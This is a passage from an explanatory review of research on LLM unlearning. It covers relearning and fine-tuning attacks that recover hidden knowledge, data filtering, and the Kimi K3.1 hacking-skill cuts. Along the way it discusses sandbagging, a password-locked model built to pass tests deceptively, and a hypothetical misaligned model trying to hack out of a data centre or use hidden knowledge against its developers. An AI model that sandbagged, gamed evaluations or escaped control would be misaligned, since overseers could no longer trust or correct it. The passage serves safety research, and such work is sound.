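Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, came closer to RTT. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set while keeping its original output probabilities on the retain set. Its loss is bounded, so the optimiser can't keep lowering it by damaging the model. They tested JensUn on 100 questions about five little-known historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas. They counted an answer as remembered if the model gave it correctly for any of several paraphrases of the question. By this measure, the original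 model, Llama 3.2 3B, knew 76% of the answers.

After unlearning all five topics, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two of them and asked about the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. This attack was weaker than RTT, which would have drawn T at random from all the topics and put 80% of the facts in it. In a version closer to RTT, they fine-tuned on 10 of the 20 questions about the Salem witch trials and recovered one of the other ten. The questions were open-ended, so lucky guesses are unlikely. Singh and colleagues ran these attacks only on JensUn, so the results can't be compared with those for an older method.

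This result is surprisingly good for a method that trains only on outputs, since Lee and colleagues' model kept its Korean even though its outputs were perfectly matched. Another of Singh and colleagues' experiments shows that JensUn can leave knowledge behind. When they unlearned for 200 steps and then fine-tuned on the retain set, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 0% to 23%. After 400 steps of unlearning, the same fine-tuning raised it to only 3%. The extra steps may have removed the remaining facts, or may have only hidden them from this attack.

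### When fine-tuning teaches the answers

RTT can also overstate recovery. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* argues that many attacks add information to the model, which is then mistaken for information the model had kept. One of its examples is the string that Łucki and colleagues placed before WMDP questions. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. Encoding the correct answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string itself could have held the answers.

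This calculation shows only how much information could fit in the string. The same reasoning would rule out every fine-tuning attack, because fine-tuning can change billions of weights, which could hold the recovered facts. RTT answers this objection by using independent facts, so that training on some of them doesn't teach the model the others. This also addresses a concern raised in the comments on Roger's post, that fine-tuning could restore information that unlearning had completely removed.

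Questions can still share wording patterns that hint at the correct answer, and Sondej and Yang found signs of this in their own results. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which the attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the seven others. One question asked for the purpose of a setting named "max_len", and the right answer was that it sets the maximum length of a test input. Fine-tuning on T could teach a model to exploit such clues, so some of the recovery that remains after CIR may come from better guessing.

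Open-ended questions avoid most of these clues, but they can miss knowledge that multiple-choice questions detect. With one loss that Sondej and Yang tried, the model largely stopped producing the harmful answers but could still pick them out of a list.

### When information stays hidden

Low accuracy after RTT may simply mean that unlearning broke the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied a relearning attack to models unlearned on WMDP with different methods. The RMU model's accuracy rose by 27 points. The gradient ascent and GD models gained about one point at most, but they had also become at least a hundred times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Three other methods also showed almost no recovery, because they had barely changed the model. A tester should therefore check the final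 accuracy and the model's general ability as well as the rise in accuracy.

The MMLU and WikiText scores for CIR and MCU rule out a general collapse in the model's abilities, but damage limited to knowledge related to the forgotten facts is harder to rule out. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, RMU left perplexity on WikiText unchanged but cut accuracy on related MMLU subjects, such as virology and computer security, by 28% of its original value.

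Facts are harder to test for when unlearning has hidden them one by one. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, point out that the activation a weight multiplies in a linear layer is a factor in that weight's gradient. If the activation is close to zero throughout the attacker's text, fine-tuning hardly moves the weight. So if unlearning changed weights that respond to only one fact, training on other facts would not undo the change, whether it had erased the fact or only blocked access to it.

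Chen and colleagues built on this idea with a method that sets to zero the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on the retain set recovered none of the lost accuracy. But 42.9% is far above chance, so the weights still held many of the answers even though the model resisted the attack well. The method also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by 12 points.

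The distinction matters most for CIR and MCU, because RTT works by undoing a change that T and V share, and both methods are designed to leave little shared change. Xiao and colleagues' rule predicts low recovery along minor components whether or not any information has been removed. MLP breaking only requires a module's output to stop pointing in its old direction, and the new output could still carry a trace of the answer. The attack on activations doesn't show whether the information is gone, because it too trains only on T. But erasing a set of independent facts would probably also take many small, separate changes, so we would expect low scores whether the information was erased or only hidden.

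A variant of Deeb and Roger's hidden-birthdays experiment could help separate the two. In the original, GD may have blocked all the birthdays in the same way. The variant could hide each fact with a separate change, in a model certain to contain them all, and test whether RTT still recovers them. Testers can also attack the facts in V without using T, through jailbreaks or by reading the activations. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

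The attack may also be poorly tuned. Xiao and colleagues retrained for up to 100 passes and reported the best smoothed accuracy along the way. This guards against stopping too early or too late, but not against a bad learning rate, which could have made RepNoise look successful. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports that relearning tends to need fewer examples when the attacker's training data has the same format as the developer's unlearning data. An attacker who doesn't know that format may therefore recover less from the same weights.

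All these problems could arise by accident, but a developer who wanted to pass the test without removing anything might also create them on purpose, as with the password-locked model from the discussion under Roger's post. A low RTT score from such a developer's model would be weak evidence that the information was removed, unless the evaluator knew something about how the model was trained.

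## What the results mean for unlearning as a safeguard

When unlearning only hides a model's knowledge, the risk depends on what an adversary can do to the model. The adversary may be a user who can only send prompts, someone who has a copy of the weights, or the model itself.

### What hidden knowledge is worth

Users of a commercial chatbot can send prompts and read the answers, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Hiding knowledge from these users works until someone finds a prompt that brings it out. The standard automated search for jailbreaks failed on an RMU model until Łucki and colleagues adapted it, so hiding knowledge can make an attacker's work harder. The company can also screen prompts and answers. No single measure is reliable, though. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reports that sophisticated attackers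 succeed around half the time when they have ten attempts. Developers therefore combine safeguards so that the failure of one does less harm, and unlearning that only hides knowledge could be a useful addition.

Unlearning offers much less protection against someone who holds the weights. Five training examples were enough to undo RMU, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo existing techniques for making models resist tampering. Fine-tuning can also undo a safeguard by accident. In the same paper, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

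The developer can't repair the damage because nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer also loses much of its ability to monitor use and update safeguards, as Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 also found that misuse was harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, and that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The 2025 update estimated that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

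Even if unlearning truly removed information from a model's weights, someone with the right documents could still teach it to the model. But that person would have to collect the documents first, and O'Brien and colleagues think this could become the main obstacle. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous information.

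Roger is also concerned about a model that works against its developers. It is hard to say how useful hidden knowledge would be to such a model. Unlearning trains a model not to state a fact when asked, but the fact may still influence the model's plans. RTT provides only indirect evidence about this, because its attacker changes the weights and a model ordinarily can't change its own. Still, a developer who doesn't know what would bring the knowledge back can't safely assume that the model will never use it.

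### Roger's case for removal

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger argues that removing information would protect against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, and that developers can test whether it has been removed. A model might deliberately do badly on an ordinary test to keep its knowledge (sandbagging). Roger expects RTT to be fairly robust to this, because fine-tuning on similar questions pushes the model to answer as well as it can.

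Roger would remove knowledge of biology, especially virology, and most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it. A model would find these hard to work out from scratch, even if it reasoned well in ways people can't read. He would also remove some knowledge that a model could rediscover with enough thought, including known kinds of software vulnerability, methods of persuasion, and accounts of how a misaligned AI might gain power. He thinks this would still help if developers monitored the model's written reasoning, presumably because the rediscovery would show up there. Models that work on cybersecurity or alignment would keep the knowledge they need, so a developer would have to maintain several versions.

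Removal can't separate good uses of knowledge from bad ones. Students who practise on hacking puzzles need much the same knowledge as criminals who attack real systems, and Roger doubts that any technique could help a model tell the two groups apart. Removal also can't stop a model from reading a missing fact in its prompt or working it out, and more capable models will be able to work out more. Roger hopes removal will help during a period when AI is already very useful and very dangerous, but he doesn't expect it to prevent a takeover by radically superintelligent systems.

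Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not strictly require removal, since a model could in principle keep its dangerous knowledge and still resist every jailbreak. They object that people overestimate jailbreak resistance because it is hard to measure. They leave open that someone may find a less demanding standard that is still safe enough. The concession matters most for models that stay on a company's servers. For open weights, jailbreak resistance is of little use if fine-tuning restores the answers.

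Deeb and Roger first recommend that researchers state whether a new method is meant to remove information or only make it harder to reach. If the aim is removal, they recommend testing the method with RTT or a similar attack, and including knowledge from pretraining in the tests, since results on fine-tuned facts can be misleading. They also ask researchers to release their models and code so that others can try to break the method.

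### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data instead of trying to remove the knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used Llama 3.3 70B to extract a list of key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology collection. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which checked whether it was about hazardous biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining text.

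Filtering did not measurably harm the models' unrelated abilities. The models did no better than chance on biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the biology documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This attack may teach some of the answers, which RTT is designed to avoid. Even so, the filtered models resisted it more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

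An attack on the filtered models' activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models judged each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests. Such tricks can raise scores a lot on WMDP's biology questions, where always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. For a company that hosts its own model, the ability to use information in the prompt could be an advantage, because the company could give trusted users access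 to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else.

Deeb and Roger had dismissed filtering as impractical because it means pretraining again, but that objection is much weaker for a developer who is about to pretrain a new model anyway. Roger warns in his post that a large model may be able to guess facts that the filter took out, and that experiments on smaller models can't fully predict this, so the developer has to get the filter right the first time. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't settle whether a large model could guess those facts, since its models were small and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the biology questions.

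Several leading developers have said publicly that they filter pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has since published figures for a much larger open-weight model. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the tasks used in reinforcement learning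 (training by trial and reward).

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws. A similar version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%, and the earlier K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore prevented fewer than ten of the roughly 57 percentage points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3.

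This is a weaker test of filtering than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with more post-training, so the cuts probably came too late to affect what K3 had learned in pretraining. Moonshot also wanted to keep general coding ability, and a model that understands code well can presumably find many flaws without having studied attacks. The company said it only wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek had already scored 85.7%.

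### Teaching false facts

Roger has some hope for a method that leaves the true facts in place but adds many false ones. If a developer trains a model on documents full of convincing errors about a subject, the model may be unable to separate the true information from the false, which would be almost as bad as having no information. In his example, a model tries to hack its way out of a data centre, but 90% of the vulnerabilities it has learned are fake, and trying a fake one would probably get it caught.

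RIA was the simplest version of this idea, and it failed. The errors also mustn't follow a pattern. A commenter on Roger's post pointed out that if a developer replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker who noticed could reverse the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues tried a more elaborate version, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote WMDP's biology documents in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with drastic changes. They mixed the rewrites into the last phase of pretraining. The false documents seemed to slow later relearning slightly, but the researchers found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training filtered models on the false documents often raised their biology scores. The researchers suspect that the text familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess, and that documents rewritten one at a time didn't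 form a coherent set of false beliefs.

Unlearning might work if the model is trained on better documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models held false beliefs that researchers had given them. Training on synthetic documents often produced genuine belief, but prompting the model or editing its internal mechanisms did not.

Roger also has ethical reservations. Ordinary users could receive the fabricated information and act on it. The protection would also weaken if people catalogued the errors, or asked the same question many times and checked the answers against an outside source. He adds that deceiving a model could damage a company's relationship with it. If the company later offered the AI payment for cooperating, for example, the AI would have less reason to believe the offer.

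### From hundreds of facts to a whole field

Deeb and Roger's test covered 785 questions per dataset. The biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used has more than 24,000 documents and is only a stand-in for the hazardous literature. A small sample can represent a large field only if unlearning affects the rest of the field in the same way as the sampled facts. Deeb and Roger made their unlearning text from the test questions, but a developer would have to unlearn from general documents and then test on facts that nobody had specifically targeted.

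A small sample also can't rule out modest amounts of surviving knowledge. A model that still knows 6% of the facts and guesses the rest among four options would score about 29.5%. With the 314 questions in two choices of V, that is within the margin of error around the 25% expected from guessing alone. In a hypothetical field of 100,000 facts, the model would still know 6,000. More questions would narrow the margin, but they are hard to write because each must be independent of the others.

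Most of the unlearning experiments also used much smaller models than Kimi K3, with about eight billion weights rather than nearly three trillion. RTT takes more compute than an ordinary exam because it requires fine-tuning at many learning rates, and the compute needed grows with the model. A larger model may also be better at inferring a fact in V from what it learned elsewhere, so facts that are independent for a small model may not be for a large one.

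The test is even harder to apply to skills. To check whether a model had unlearned how to program, a tester would need one set of programming problems for T and another for V, and practice on T couldn't help with V. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that such problems are hard to find, and they left skill-based questions out of WMDP-Deduped for the same reason. Its cybersecurity score therefore mostly reflects what a model has memorised about the subject, while Moonshot's test measures whether a model can break into software.

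Roger thinks developers could unlearn many skills as if they were facts, because skills depend on knowledge. For instance, a model can't write Python without knowing the syntax, and current models probably couldn't reinvent recursion (having a function call itself) if they lost the pattern. One commenter doubted that facts and skills would behave alike, citing interpretability research that suggests networks store memorised facts and learned skills in different kinds of circuit. Even if Roger is right, testers would need a way to measure the result without teaching the skill again. They could use Lee and colleagues' method of comparing the model with one that never learned the skill, but they would have to train that second model.
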